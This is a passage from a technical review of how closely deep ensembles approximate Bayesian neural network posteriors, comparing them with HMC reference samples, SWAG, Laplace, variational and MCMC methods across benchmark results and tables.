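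| SGHMC, cyclical steps | 89.63 | 92.67 | 0.099 | 76.43 | 80.93 | 0.194 |
| SGHMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.46 | 90.96 | 0.111 | 73.42 | 79.65 | 0.205 |

The ensemble is much closer to HMC than mean-field variational inference is, and about as close as SGLD, which was designed to sample the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble beat SGLD and SGHMC on total variation for clean images, but their table shows both slightly ahead of the ensemble. The ensemble did beat both on agreement for corrupted images.

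The rows for the single network and HMC give a rough scale for these numbers. On clean images, the ensemble closes 71% of the gap between the single network and HMC in agreement and 65% in total variation, compared with 38% and 47% for variational inference. On corrupted images, the ensemble closes only 52% and 57%. The comparison with variational inference supports Wilson and Izmailov's claim that ensembles are closer to the Bayesian average than a standard method that is called Bayesian.

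The ensemble is still not close to HMC, though. It disagrees with HMC on 8.5% of the clean images, nearly as many as the 9.3% that HMC gets wrong. The HMC error rate comes from *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander, 2022), which reports an accuracy of 90.68% for the three chains together, calculated from the published samples. The ensemble also had 50 members instead of the usual five, and a smaller one would probably be further from HMC.

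### Other ensembles against the same samples

The ensemble in the 2021 study may not have been the best match for the HMC posterior. Izmailov and colleagues tuned weight decay for accuracy, and the value they chose corresponds to a prior variance of 1/10, whereas they ran HMC with 1/5. Balabanov and colleagues retrained an ensemble of 50 with the weight decay that the Bayesian derivation prescribes and without early stopping. It came slightly closer to HMC, with 92.5% agreement and a total variation of 0.100.

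They came even closer by training every member with dropout and taking one random pass through each at prediction time. This ensemble reached 94.1% and 0.080. On CIFAR-100, agreement rose from 71.4% for the ordinary ensemble to 77.2%. However, the comparison favours the new method because they chose the dropout rate to match the HMC results.

Balabanov and colleagues also used tiny networks to classify points in a plane, a problem small enough for a thorough HMC run. Ordinary ensembles of 1,024 members agreed with HMC on 98.3% to 99.1% of points in the region around the data, and on 95.2% to 96.8% over a region ten times as wide in each direction. Total variation distance from HMC over the wider region was still 0.044 to 0.075. Having too few members is unlikely to explain the remaining difference in ensembles this large. Such a gap would be expected if ensembles do not converge to the posterior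 as they grow.

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023), a larger comparison, was less favourable to plain ensembles. It measured many methods' total variation from the published HMC samples. MC dropout, SWAG (a Gaussian fitted to the weights that training passes through) and iVON (a newer variational method) all came closer to HMC than the deep ensemble did, although each stays around a single mode. Ensembles of these methods came closer still. Last-layer Laplace was barely better than a single network, which fits Wilson and Izmailov's ranking of ensembles above the Laplace approximation.

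The result weakens two other claims. Wilson and Izmailov expected a new basin to add more than further samples from the same one, yet here the spread around one solution helped more than several solutions without spread. iVON is also a mean-field method, like the one that did worse than the ensemble in 2021. The two methods' results probably differ because of how well the optimiser fits the Gaussian, so the 2021 figures understate what mean-field variational inference can do.

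A competition at NeurIPS 2021 scored entries by how closely they matched HMC. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) reports that all the winners approximated several modes. According to *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), an ensemble of iVON solutions came first, with 78.7% agreement with HMC on CIFAR-10, followed by a combination of SWAG and SGLD (77.8%) and a form of anchored ensemble (77.3%). Although these entries were built to match HMC, all three disagreed with it on more than a fifth of the images. The figures are not included in the table above because the task used a different network from the 2021 study.

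### Where the better approximation predicts worse

On clean images HMC was the most accurate method. It also had a lower negative log-likelihood than the ensemble of 50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and film reviews labelled positive or negative. It was slightly better at telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images (AUROC 0.857 against 0.853) and clearly better at telling them from images of house numbers (0.881 against 0.853). Its calibration was worse, with Balabanov and colleagues reporting a calibration error of 0.059 for HMC and 0.028 for their ordinary ensemble.

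On corrupted images, the order of accuracy reversed. HMC classified 70.91% of them correctly, the ensemble 76.99% and SGLD 78.80%. HMC did no better than a single trained network, although it had been six points more accurate on clean images. Under the strongest pixelation, HMC was 44% accurate and a single MAP solution was 69% accurate.

Making an ensemble agree more closely with HMC also made it less accurate on corrupted images. The dropout ensemble of Balabanov and colleagues agreed with HMC on 83.1% of these images, compared with 79.8% for their ordinary ensemble, but its accuracy was 76.32%, compared with 78.48%. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the gains reported for approximate Bayesian methods on corrupted data may be a sign that these methods approximate the posterior poorly.

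Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain the failure with pixels that never vary. In the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always zero. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood. Its posterior is therefore the same as its prior, and each posterior sample gives it a random value. If noise makes the pixel nonzero at test time, that random weight affects the prediction. In a MAP solution, weight decay has pulled the weight to zero, so the noisy pixel has no effect.

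Averaging does not remove the error, because the units are nonlinear. Suppose a ReLU unit receives a signal of 1 from the ordinary pixels, and a normally black pixel now has the value 2. If the weight on that pixel is zero, the unit outputs 1. If the weight is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the unit's input is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and its average output is about 1.40. In a linear unit, the positive and negative draws would cancel and the average would stay at 1.

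Weight decay had the same effect on the unused weight in the earlier two-weight linear model, so the ensemble lacked uncertainty that the posterior has. For image classifiers, lacking that uncertainty protects the ensemble, because its members ignore inputs that carried no information in training. This protection depends on weight decay. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues note that without explicit regularisation, the weights on such inputs stay at their random starting values.

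Their proof extends beyond black pixels to any direction onto which all the training inputs have the same projection. Along such a direction, the posterior for the first-layer weights equals the prior, while a MAP solution sets those weights to zero. In convolutional networks, the same holds for the small patches that the first layer processes. Noise breaks such regularities, so it should hurt the Bayesian average most, and rotation or shearing should do less harm. The experiments followed that pattern. Noise along the 50 directions in which MNIST images vary least hurt the Bayesian average and left the MAP solution almost unaffected, whereas noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected the two similarly.

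The remedy they propose changes the prior and keeps the averaging. They give the first layer a prior whose variance is small in the directions where the training inputs barely vary:

$$p(w^1)=\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I).$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. With this prior, HMC became competitive with ensembles on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on images from another source. But HMC still did worse than a MAP solution when the corruption changed the contrast, and the new prior alone hardly helped a convolutional network on MNIST.

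The poor result on corrupted images is therefore stronger evidence against one common prior than against Bayesian averaging. It still matters for judging ensembles, because users would not always want the posterior that ensembles are supposed to approximate. An ensemble may score well under distribution shift because of how it differs from that posterior.

### Whether the chains covered the posterior

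These measurements rely on three chains to represent the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with the R̂ statistic, which compares the variance of all chains pooled with the variance inside each one. A value near 1 means a single chain varies about as much as all of them together. R̂ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on clean CIFAR-10 images. It was very large for some individual weights, so the chains did not sample the same distribution over weights. Izmailov and colleagues found no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions, but they acknowledge that a sampler can always miss regions that hold most of the posterior mass.

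Sharma and colleagues, in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022), examined the same samples on corrupted images. All three chains agreed on the top class for 90% of the clean test images, but for fewer than 60% under some corruptions. To test whether having too few samples could cause this, they built artificial chains by resampling the first chain with replacement. These agreed on more than 94% of images in every dataset, so sampling noise within a chain is too small to explain the difference. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the chains do not faithfully represent the posterior predictive distribution and that further chains would probably find new regions.

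The objection is strong for corrupted images, where the chains differ most, and weaker for clean ones. It also means the HMC row of the table should be read as a measure of how much the chains differ, not as a ceiling for other methods. The dropout ensemble's 94.1% agreement is slightly above that row's 94.01%, and *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) reports 94.6% for a sampler with learned dynamics. An average over more chains could lie closer to the ensemble or further from it, and nobody has run enough chains to find out. Small differences in the table, such as the one between the ensemble and SGLD, are therefore weak evidence about which method is closer to the true posterior.

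### One prior and one small network

The posterior in the table also depends on the prior, a Gaussian of variance 1/5 on every weight. Izmailov and colleagues tried other variances and found that performance fell when the variance was too small but changed little across a wide range of larger values. On the film reviews, three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. Priors with similar accuracy can still give different predictions, though, and the researchers did not measure the ensemble's distance from HMC under the other priors. The choice of prior can matter a great deal on corrupted images, as the results with the modified first-layer prior show.

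The networks were also weaker than the ones people use. Without augmentation, a single ResNet-20 reached 83.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a single network in later experiments by Villecroze and colleagues reached 92.82%. No comparable HMC reference exists for larger networks trained with augmentation, so it is unknown whether the ensemble would agree with HMC to a similar degree for them.

### Cold posteriors

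A further dispute is over whether the ordinary posterior is the right target at all. One can sharpen or flatten it by a temperature T:

$$p_T(\theta\mid D)\propto\big(p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big)^{1/T}.$$

Bayes' rule corresponds to a temperature of T = 1. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Bayesian neural networks predicted worse at T = 1 than a single trained network and needed a lower temperature, which gives a "cold" posterior, to do well. This matters for ensembles because the distribution contracts onto its peaks, where trained networks lie, as T approaches zero. If cold posteriors predict better, an ensemble could score well because it differs from the Bayesian posterior.

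Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation by rerunning the code of Wenzel and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and changing one setting at a time. The figures are percentage accuracy for the version with batch normalisation.

| Training data | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 87.46 | 91.12 |
| Without augmentation | 86.93 | 85.20 |

Cooling the posterior helped only when the training data were augmented. One plausible reason is that augmentation effectively enlarges the dataset, which should narrow the posterior, but the standard formula does not account for this. In HMC runs on film reviews, T = 1 (no cooling) gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the temperatures tested.

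Noci and colleagues showed in 2021 that data augmentation is sufficient to produce the cold posterior effect but not necessary. Cooling may also help under distribution shift. On noisy digits, HMC at T = 0.001 matched an ordinary trained network, while HMC at T = 1 did far worse. But Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.01 helped on some noise corruptions, hurt on others and made no significant difference on average across the corrupted digits.

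### Reference posteriors since 2021

HMC runs on this scale are still rare. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) tests its sampler on the same ResNet-20 because the 2021 samples are public. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) uses SGHMC, which is biased, because HMC would take too much computation. *Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2026) has no true posterior samples for its neural-network task and scores the samplers on test likelihood. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) repeats the earlier doubts about the chains.

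*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (Mohan and Scaife, 2024) found a higher test error for an ensemble than for HMC. The network had 232,444 weights and was trained on 584 images to sort radio galaxies into two types. Two HMC chains of 200,000 iterations took 170 hours on two graphics processors. With augmented training images, HMC's test error was 4.16% and that of mean-field variational inference was 3.94%. An ensemble of ten had 7.69%, close to MC dropout at 7.88% and better than last-layer Laplace at 8.85%.

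In Mohan and Scaife's study of galaxy images, variational inference matched HMC and the ensemble did not, the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result. The test set had only 104 images, so the gap between HMC and the ensemble amounts to fewer than four galaxies. The variational method needed a temperature of 0.01, while HMC needed no cooling. Mohan and Scaife compared the methods by error and calibration, but two methods can have equal error and still make different predictions. Their HMC trajectories were about 30 times shorter than Izmailov and colleagues recommend for a prior of that width, which makes it harder for a chain to travel far. The study is still a reason not to assume that the CIFAR-10 ranking holds for small scientific datasets.

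## Experiments on the solutions that members reach, and on sampling around them

A comparison with HMC measures the distance between two forecasts but doesn't explain it. Wilson and Izmailov argued that ensembles succeed because a new random start leads to a different function, while samples around one solution mostly repeat the same one. Fort and colleagues tested this by comparing the networks directly.

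### Measuring how much networks differ

They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet from several random starts. They then generated more networks around each solution in four ways: steps in random directions through weight space, dropout, a Gaussian with an independent width for each weight, and a Gaussian that also captured a few correlated directions. They fitted both Gaussians to weights from near the end of training. For each pair of networks, they measured the fraction of test images that the two labelled differently.

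Inaccurate networks disagree more often simply because they make more errors, so Fort and colleagues divided this fraction by the error rate and worked out two limits for comparison. If a network of accuracy a makes its errors independently of a reference network of accuracy a*, then with C classes the two differ on a fraction

$$d_{\max}=1-a\,a^*-\frac{(1-a)(1-a^*)}{C-1}$$

of the images. The subtracted terms are the chance that both are right and the chance that both give the same wrong label. Two independent networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes would differ on 18.9% of images. The other limit describes a network that is only a damaged copy of the reference, with some labels changed at random:

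$$d_{\min}=\frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{Ca^*-1}.$$

A copy of a 90% network that has dropped to 85% differs from it on only 5.6% of images.

Networks trained from separate starts had almost orthogonal weight vectors, and they combined accuracy with disagreement better than samples from any of the four methods. Samples around one solution disagreed with it more only as they became less accurate. The advantage of separate starts was larger on harder datasets and with stronger networks. Even networks from separate starts disagreed less than the upper limit, so their errors partly coincide.

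Fort and colleagues also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, five at a time, on pictures of house numbers, which CIFAR-10 does not contain. They summed the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the five predictions from their average.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints from one training run | 0.153 |
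| Gaussian with correlated directions | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent widths | 0.034 |

Dividing by five gives the disagreement term from the entropy split, which is about 0.077 nats for separate starts and 0.007 for the simplest Gaussian. In another test, different starting weights contributed more variety than different orderings of the training examples. A single run of a sampler that repeatedly raises and lowers its step size to move between solutions also found less varied functions than separate runs did.

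These figures are good evidence that training from separate starts adds variety that common single-solution methods miss. They do not show how much variety the posterior has around one solution, because the widths of the Gaussians came from the last stretch of training, not the posterior. More variety also does not necessarily mean a closer approximation, since SWAG and iVON came closer to the HMC samples than a plain ensemble did.

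### Low-loss paths between solutions

The phrase "separate modes" suggests peaks with low ground between them. A straight line between two trained networks fits that picture. With VGG-16, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the test error halfway along the line reached 90%, which is chance for ten classes. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that a bent line can avoid the bad region. Their procedure is:

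1. Train two networks from different starts and keep their weights fixed as the ends of the path.
2. Place a third weight setting halfway between them, as a movable bend.
3. Pick a random point on the path, compute the training loss there, and move the bend to lower it.
4. Repeat until the loss is low along the whole path.

In several modern architectures, a path with one bend was enough to join two independently trained networks while keeping training loss and test error nearly constant. Draxler and colleagues independently found such paths with a method from quantum chemistry, and researchers call this mode connectivity. The paths are not unique, since two runs between the same VGG-16 endpoints produced bends 29.6 units apart, while the endpoints were 50 units apart. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) extended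 the work from paths to multi-dimensional regions of low loss that join many independently trained networks.

The functions still change along these paths. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of a path with those of a network further along it. From about 40% of the way, this pair had as low a test error as the two ends averaged together. Fort and colleagues also found that networks along such a path had the same accuracy but predicted different labels. The solutions are therefore better pictured as a winding valley, along which the function changes gradually, than as isolated minima. This makes it less clear that each mode has its own share of the posterior. Wild and colleagues' theorem, which gives each minimum the probability of its basin, assumes that the minima are separate. In a valley, we would need to know where along it members settle, and how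 that compares with where the posterior mass lies.

A path of good networks may hold little posterior mass, because mass also depends on how wide the low-loss region around the path is. In *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, Ryum and Kang (2026) fitted Gaussian mean-field variational posteriors to ResNet-20 networks of increasing width and followed the straight line between two of them. In the widest networks, the loss at the centre of the Gaussian stayed fairly low along the line after they rescaled the confidence of its predictions, but the averaged prediction of networks drawn from the Gaussian did much worse halfway along.

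They traced the failure to the hidden layers. Halfway between two solutions, each layer's output had about a quarter of its usual squared size relative to its input, while the random variation in the weights was unchanged. The noise was therefore about four times as large relative to the signal. Halving the standard deviations of the weights there recovered most of the accuracy in the widest networks. Networks between two solutions seem to tolerate only smaller changes to their weights than the solutions do, which suggests less volume around them. The experiment covers only straight lines and one kind of approximate posterior, so the curved paths could behave differently.

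### How much variety one basin holds

If the solutions are connected, an ensemble might find enough variety without leaving one region. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, using "basin" for a region in which any weighted average of the members' weights is still a good network. They relied on a 2020 finding by Frankle and colleagues that runs end in one such region if they share the first part of training and then see the data in different orders. Their "constrained" ensemble consists of five branches trained from a shared early checkpoint. In a second version, each branch is also trained to imitate one member of an ordinary deep ensemble, a technique called distillation. The figures are test accuracy in percent for ensembles of five.

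| Dataset and network | One network | Deep ensemble | One basin, constrained | One basin, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 93.01 | 94.43 | 94.17 | 94.46 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 73.44 | 78.15 | 75.92 | 77.56 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-20 | 55.36 | 62.85 | 59.83 | 62.61 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 54.91 | 59.88 | 57.81 | 58.70 |
| Tiny ImageNet, vision transformer | 35.57 | 44.05 | 39.50 | 42.31 |

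Without distillation from other basins, the single-basin ensemble gets about half of the deep ensemble's gain on the harder tasks. With distillation, the single-basin ResNet ensembles nearly match the deep ensemble, and Lion and colleagues conclude that one basin contains functional diversity comparable to that of several basins.

The paper's figures support a weaker conclusion. On CIFAR-100, the distilled members average 75.33% individually, and combining them adds 2.2 points, compared with 2.4 for the constrained members and 4.7 for separately trained ones. Tiny ImageNet shows the same pattern, with gains of 3.9, 4.0 and 7.5 points. Distillation improved each member but did not increase the gain from combining them. A single basin does contain very good networks, but these experiments found less useful variety there than among networks trained from separate starts.

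Symmetry might explain some of the apparent distance between solutions. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that all solutions of wide networks lie in one basin once their hidden units are suitably reordered. Lion and colleagues reordered the hidden units of trained ensemble members to bring the members closer together. Random weighted averages of five members' weights still lost 41 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 68 before reordering. Reordering could not have removed the members' disagreement, because it does not change the function each member computes.

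### A Gaussian around each member

Separate starts and local sampling capture different things, so a natural step is to combine them. Wilson and Izmailov's MultiSWAG does this with SWAG, which continues training from a finished solution at a constant learning rate and records the weights after each epoch. If the recorded weights have mean θ̄, SWAG draws networks from

$$\mathcal N\Big(\bar\theta,\;\tfrac12\big(\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\big)\Big),$$

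where the first matrix holds the variance of each weight and the second captures correlations in a limited number of directions. MultiSWAG fits one such Gaussian per member and averages predictions over samples from all of them. A mixture of Laplace approximations, which Eschenhagen and colleagues proposed in 2021, puts a Laplace approximation at each member instead, often in the last layer only. Both turn the ensemble's point masses into a sum of M bumps with width.

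In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn and colleagues measured the gain across ensemble sizes. They trained each network 30 times on images, film-review sentences and molecules, and built plain and widened ensembles from the same trained networks. They compared five methods by log score, which is the log-likelihood, so higher is better. The table gives each method's average rank from 1 (best) to 5. "Averaged weights" uses SWAG's mean θ̄ without its spread, and "refined Laplace" reshapes the Gaussian with a normalizing flow.

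| Members | Plain | Averaged weights | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Refined Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Sampling around each member's solution helped a single network a lot and a pair somewhat. With ten or more members, the plain ensemble ranked first, and with 20 it beat almost every ensemble that added this sampling. Some ensembles with sampling did marginally better, but only on the molecule data. Among the larger ensembles, those that used averaged weights without sampling ranked above those that used SWAG, so part of the benefit usually credited to SWAG's sampling may come from the better solution it samples around.

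Jordahn and colleagues checked whether their setup had put the widened ensembles at a disadvantage. Drawing more than 200 samples made no difference. Shrinking all the Gaussians by a common factor improved the log score in nearly every case, so they had been too wide for use in an ensemble. One likely reason is that their widths were tuned on single networks, and forecasts that are each well calibrated can become underconfident when averaged. For example, if two forecasters start from even odds and independent evidence leads each to put an event at 0.8, their combined evidence gives odds of 16 to 1, or about 0.94, but their average is still 0.8. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width beat both the full Gaussians and the plain ensemble, most clearly with five or ten members. Tuning the widths jointly might therefore recover some of the gain.

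The widened ensembles were still better than plain ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs, an advantage that the papers on MultiSWAG and Laplace mixtures had also reported. With ten or more members, this advantage was very small and came with a worse log score on familiar data. Jordahn and colleagues recommend plain ensembles when memory allows many members, and last-layer Laplace when it allows only a few.

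### Samplers that start from trained members

MCMC can follow the actual shape of the region around a solution, which a Gaussian only approximates, but the chain must first reach a good region. *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) ran chains from random weights on small regression networks and found that many got stuck near their starting point, especially with ReLU units. HMC with fixed settings beat a simple linear model in only 1% of experiments. The paper then trained an ordinary ensemble and started one chain at each member, using the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning form of HMC. This reduced the required warm-up, the early part of the chain that is discarded, from 10,000 steps to 100.

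The method is a deep ensemble when it takes only one sample per chain, at the start. Ten samples per chain gave most of the improvement over the ensemble. On airfoil noise data, the log score rose from 0.19 for the ensemble to 0.50 with ten samples and 0.58 with 1,000. On protein data, it rose from −1.05 to −0.78 with ten samples and −0.75 with 1,000. On the energy dataset, however, the score did not improve until the chains were much longer.

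Those networks had two hidden layers of 16 units, and the sampler still took far longer than training. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, replaced it with one that moves through weight space at constant speed. With d weights and a direction u of length 1, it follows

$$d\theta=u\,dt,\qquad du=(I-uu^\top)\left(\frac{\nabla\log p(\theta\mid D)}{d-1}\,dt+\eta\,dW\right).$$

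The gradient turns the direction u towards higher posterior density, the term η dW turns it randomly, and the factor in front keeps its length at 1. The sampler has no accept-or-reject step, which would remove the error from finite step sizes but force the steps to shrink as the number of weights grows. It instead adjusts the step size to keep the error small, which leaves a slight bias.

The full procedure trains the members, runs 50,000 steps from each to settle and tune the chain, and then runs 10,000 more, keeping every tenth or hundredth step. Each step needs two gradients over the full dataset, so a chain takes 120,000 gradients. The No-U-Turn Sampler took about 1.1 million gradients. The table gives log scores, and the minutes listed for the two samplers don't include training the ensemble.

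| Dataset | Ensemble | No-U-Turn from members | Microcanonical from members | Ensemble, min | No-U-Turn, extra min | Microcanonical, extra min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.024 | 0.558 | 0.612 | 0.62 | 2.25 | 0.84 |
| Bike sharing | 0.390 | 0.625 | 0.645 | 5.67 | 48.29 | 5.40 |
| Concrete | −0.072 | 0.301 | 0.336 | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.77 |
| Energy | 1.227 | 2.072 | 2.300 | 0.39 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
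| Protein | −1.024 | −0.760 | −0.750 | 12.37 | 152.85 | 19.50 |
| Yacht | 1.623 | 2.674 | 2.859 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Microcanonical sampling improved on the ensemble everywhere and took an additional 0.95 to 4 times the ensemble's training time. Part of the gain probably comes from a weak baseline, because ensembles of networks of the same size scored 1.93 on energy and 2.55 on yacht in the 2024 paper, well above the 1.23 and 1.62 for the ensembles here. Gains on larger classifiers were uneven. On clothing images, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 88.5% for a network of 7,452 weights and from 91.8% to 92.5% for one of 61,706 weights. On film reviews, one network's log score improved from −0.562 to −0.481, while another's did not change. The largest network in these tests had about 106,000 weights.

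The method needs gradients over the full dataset, which limits it to small problems. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, tried small batches of data, using the randomness of the batches in place of the added noise. They prove that, in the limit of small steps, this leaves the target distribution unchanged if the batch noise is equally strong in every direction. Batch noise is seldom that even, so they estimate the noise in each weight's gradient and rescale to even it out. On a ten-dimensional test distribution with correlated noise, rescaling cut the squared bias from 0.502 to 0.055, compared with 0.189 for SGLD. The full-data version still had far less bias, at 0.0001.

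### Between and within basins in one study

The October 2026 study *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* compared these kinds of averaging on much larger networks, the pretrained tabular models described earlier. Hülskamp and colleagues tested ensembles of eight (four for the largest size), the variational method IVON, and stochastic-gradient sampling from each member by the 2026 method. The table gives the percentage improvement in log score across 30 classification datasets. The networks were trained on datasets of up to 1,024 rows, so the right-hand half of the table shows results outside their training range.

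| Weights | Ensemble, 1,000 rows | IVON, 1,000 | Added sampling, 1,000 | Ensemble, 10,000 rows | IVON, 10,000 | Added sampling, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3.10 | 2.38 | 0.27 | 2.65 | −0.13 | 0.35 |
| 2 million | 2.89 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 2.56 | −0.14 | 0.42 |
| 7.5 million | 2.67 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 2.82 | −0.31 | 0.08 |
| 9 million | 1.69 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 1.81 | −0.13 | 0.32 |

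Ensembling gained 1.7 to 3.1% within the training range. IVON gained 0.2 to 2.4% with eight samples and up to 2.5% with 64, but nothing on larger tables. Sampling never added more than 0.42% to an ensemble. A version of SGHMC, an older sampler, gave no reliable gain even after an extensive search for good settings.

The columns have different baselines, because Hülskamp and colleagues compared the ensemble with its average member, IVON with the single network at the centre of its Gaussian, and the sampler with the complete ensemble. An ensemble cannot have a worse log score than its average member, but the other two methods could score worse than their baselines, and IVON did. The ranking is still clear from the sizes of the gains, and it agrees with Jordahn and colleagues' results for large ensembles. Members in this study also trained on separate synthetic data, so they differed in their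 data as well as their random starts. The study used a tempered posterior because the supply of synthetic data is unlimited and an ordinary posterior would shrink to a point.

In the regression experiments, by contrast, sampling with chains started at the members' solutions gave large gains. Those networks were tiny and their datasets small, which makes the posterior around each solution wide. Networks with millions of weights trained on abundant data have less uncertainty around each solution, so local sampling adds less.

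### Disagreement and posterior weight

All these experiments measure how much networks differ or how well their average scores, and neither quantity depends on whether the members have the right posterior weights. An identity that Hülskamp and colleagues use makes the gap precise. For any distribution p and members q₁ to q_M with average q̄,

$$\frac1M\sum_{m}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_m)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar q)+\Delta,\qquad \Delta\ge 0.$$

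If p is the exact posterior predictive, the left side is the members' average distance from p, the first term on the right is the ensemble's distance from p, and Δ is the reduction due to averaging. Δ is positive whenever members disagree, but their disagreement gives no information about the ensemble's remaining distance from p, which includes every error that the members share.

In the earlier example, the posterior splits 30/70 between basins A and B. An ensemble with the same split has a disagreement term of 0.120 nats, compared with 0.106 for the 80/20 ensemble that random starts produce. A 70/30 ensemble has a higher disagreement term than either, 0.133 nats, even though it predicts 0.75 instead of the correct 0.55.

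Jordahn and colleagues tried unequal weights on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, choosing them to maximise the score on validation data, and the best weights were almost exactly equal. This supports equal weighting for prediction, but the weights do not estimate posterior mass, because networks that predict equally well get equal weights even if one of them lies in a far larger region.

Starting chains from ensemble members does not show how much posterior probability each member's region holds, because each chain contributes the same number of samples and seldom moves to another member's region. The samples would represent the regions in the right proportions only if the chains crossed between them many times. Even the three HMC chains on CIFAR-10 gave different predictions for many of the corrupted images.

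## Benchmarks against variational, dropout, Laplace and sampling methods

HMC takes far too much computation for most practical networks, so comparisons between ensembles and other approximate Bayesian methods rely mainly on benchmarks. Researchers train each method on the same data and score its predictions against known answers.

### What a test score measures

Let p be the true probabilities of the outcomes at some input, and q a method's forecast. The expected negative log-likelihood of q is

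$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy H(p) is the same for every method, so methods differ in expected score only through their distance from the truth. The posterior predictive does not appear in the formula. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and exact Bayesian inference under the chosen prior gives 0.6. A method that reproduces 0.6 has an expected score of 0.632. A method that forecasts 0.7 has a better expected score, 0.611, although it is further from the posterior predictive.

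Ranking methods by predictive score would agree on average with ranking them by closeness to the posterior if the truth were a random draw from the prior, because no forecast would then have a better expected score than the posterior predictive. But researchers choose Gaussian priors on network weights mostly for convenience, so there is little reason to expect the truth to be such a draw. A benchmark can therefore show which method predicts better on a task, which is what most users need, but not which is closer to the posterior.

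### The 2017 comparison

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles of five networks with MC dropout and probabilistic backpropagation on ten regression datasets. Probabilistic backpropagation gives each weight a Gaussian distribution and updates it by passing distributions, rather than single values, through the network. All three methods used one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 on the two largest datasets. The scores for the other two methods came from their own papers. The table shows six of the datasets. RMSE is the root-mean-square error of the predicted mean. Lower is better for both scores.

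| Dataset | Log-likelihood loss: prob. backprop. | MC dropout | Ensemble | RMSE: prob. backprop. | MC dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.04 | 1.99 | 1.38 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 2.09 |
| Yacht | 1.63 | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| Protein | 2.97 | 2.89 | 2.83 | 4.73 | 4.36 | 4.71 |
| Song years | 3.60 | 3.59 | 3.35 | 8.88 | 8.85 | 8.89 |
| Concrete | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.06 | 5.67 | 5.23 | 6.03 |
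| Wine | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The ensemble had the lowest negative log-likelihood on eight of the ten datasets, while MC dropout had a lower RMSE than the ensemble on eight, though many of the gaps were within the error bars. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attributed the ensemble's higher RMSE to training on log-likelihood instead of squared error. Training on log-likelihood probably also explains part of the ensemble's advantage in negative log-likelihood. Each member predicted a separate noise level for every input, whereas the two other methods assumed one noise level for the whole dataset, so the comparison mixes the effect of averaging networks with the effect of a better noise model.

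The classification tests give a clearer comparison. On handwritten digits and house numbers, ensembles beat MC dropout on accuracy, negative log-likelihood and Brier score when both methods averaged the same number of predictions. When the digit classifiers were tested on letters, MC dropout still made some highly confident predictions, while the entropy of the ensemble's predictions rose quickly as members were added.

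### Ten-member ensembles under growing shift

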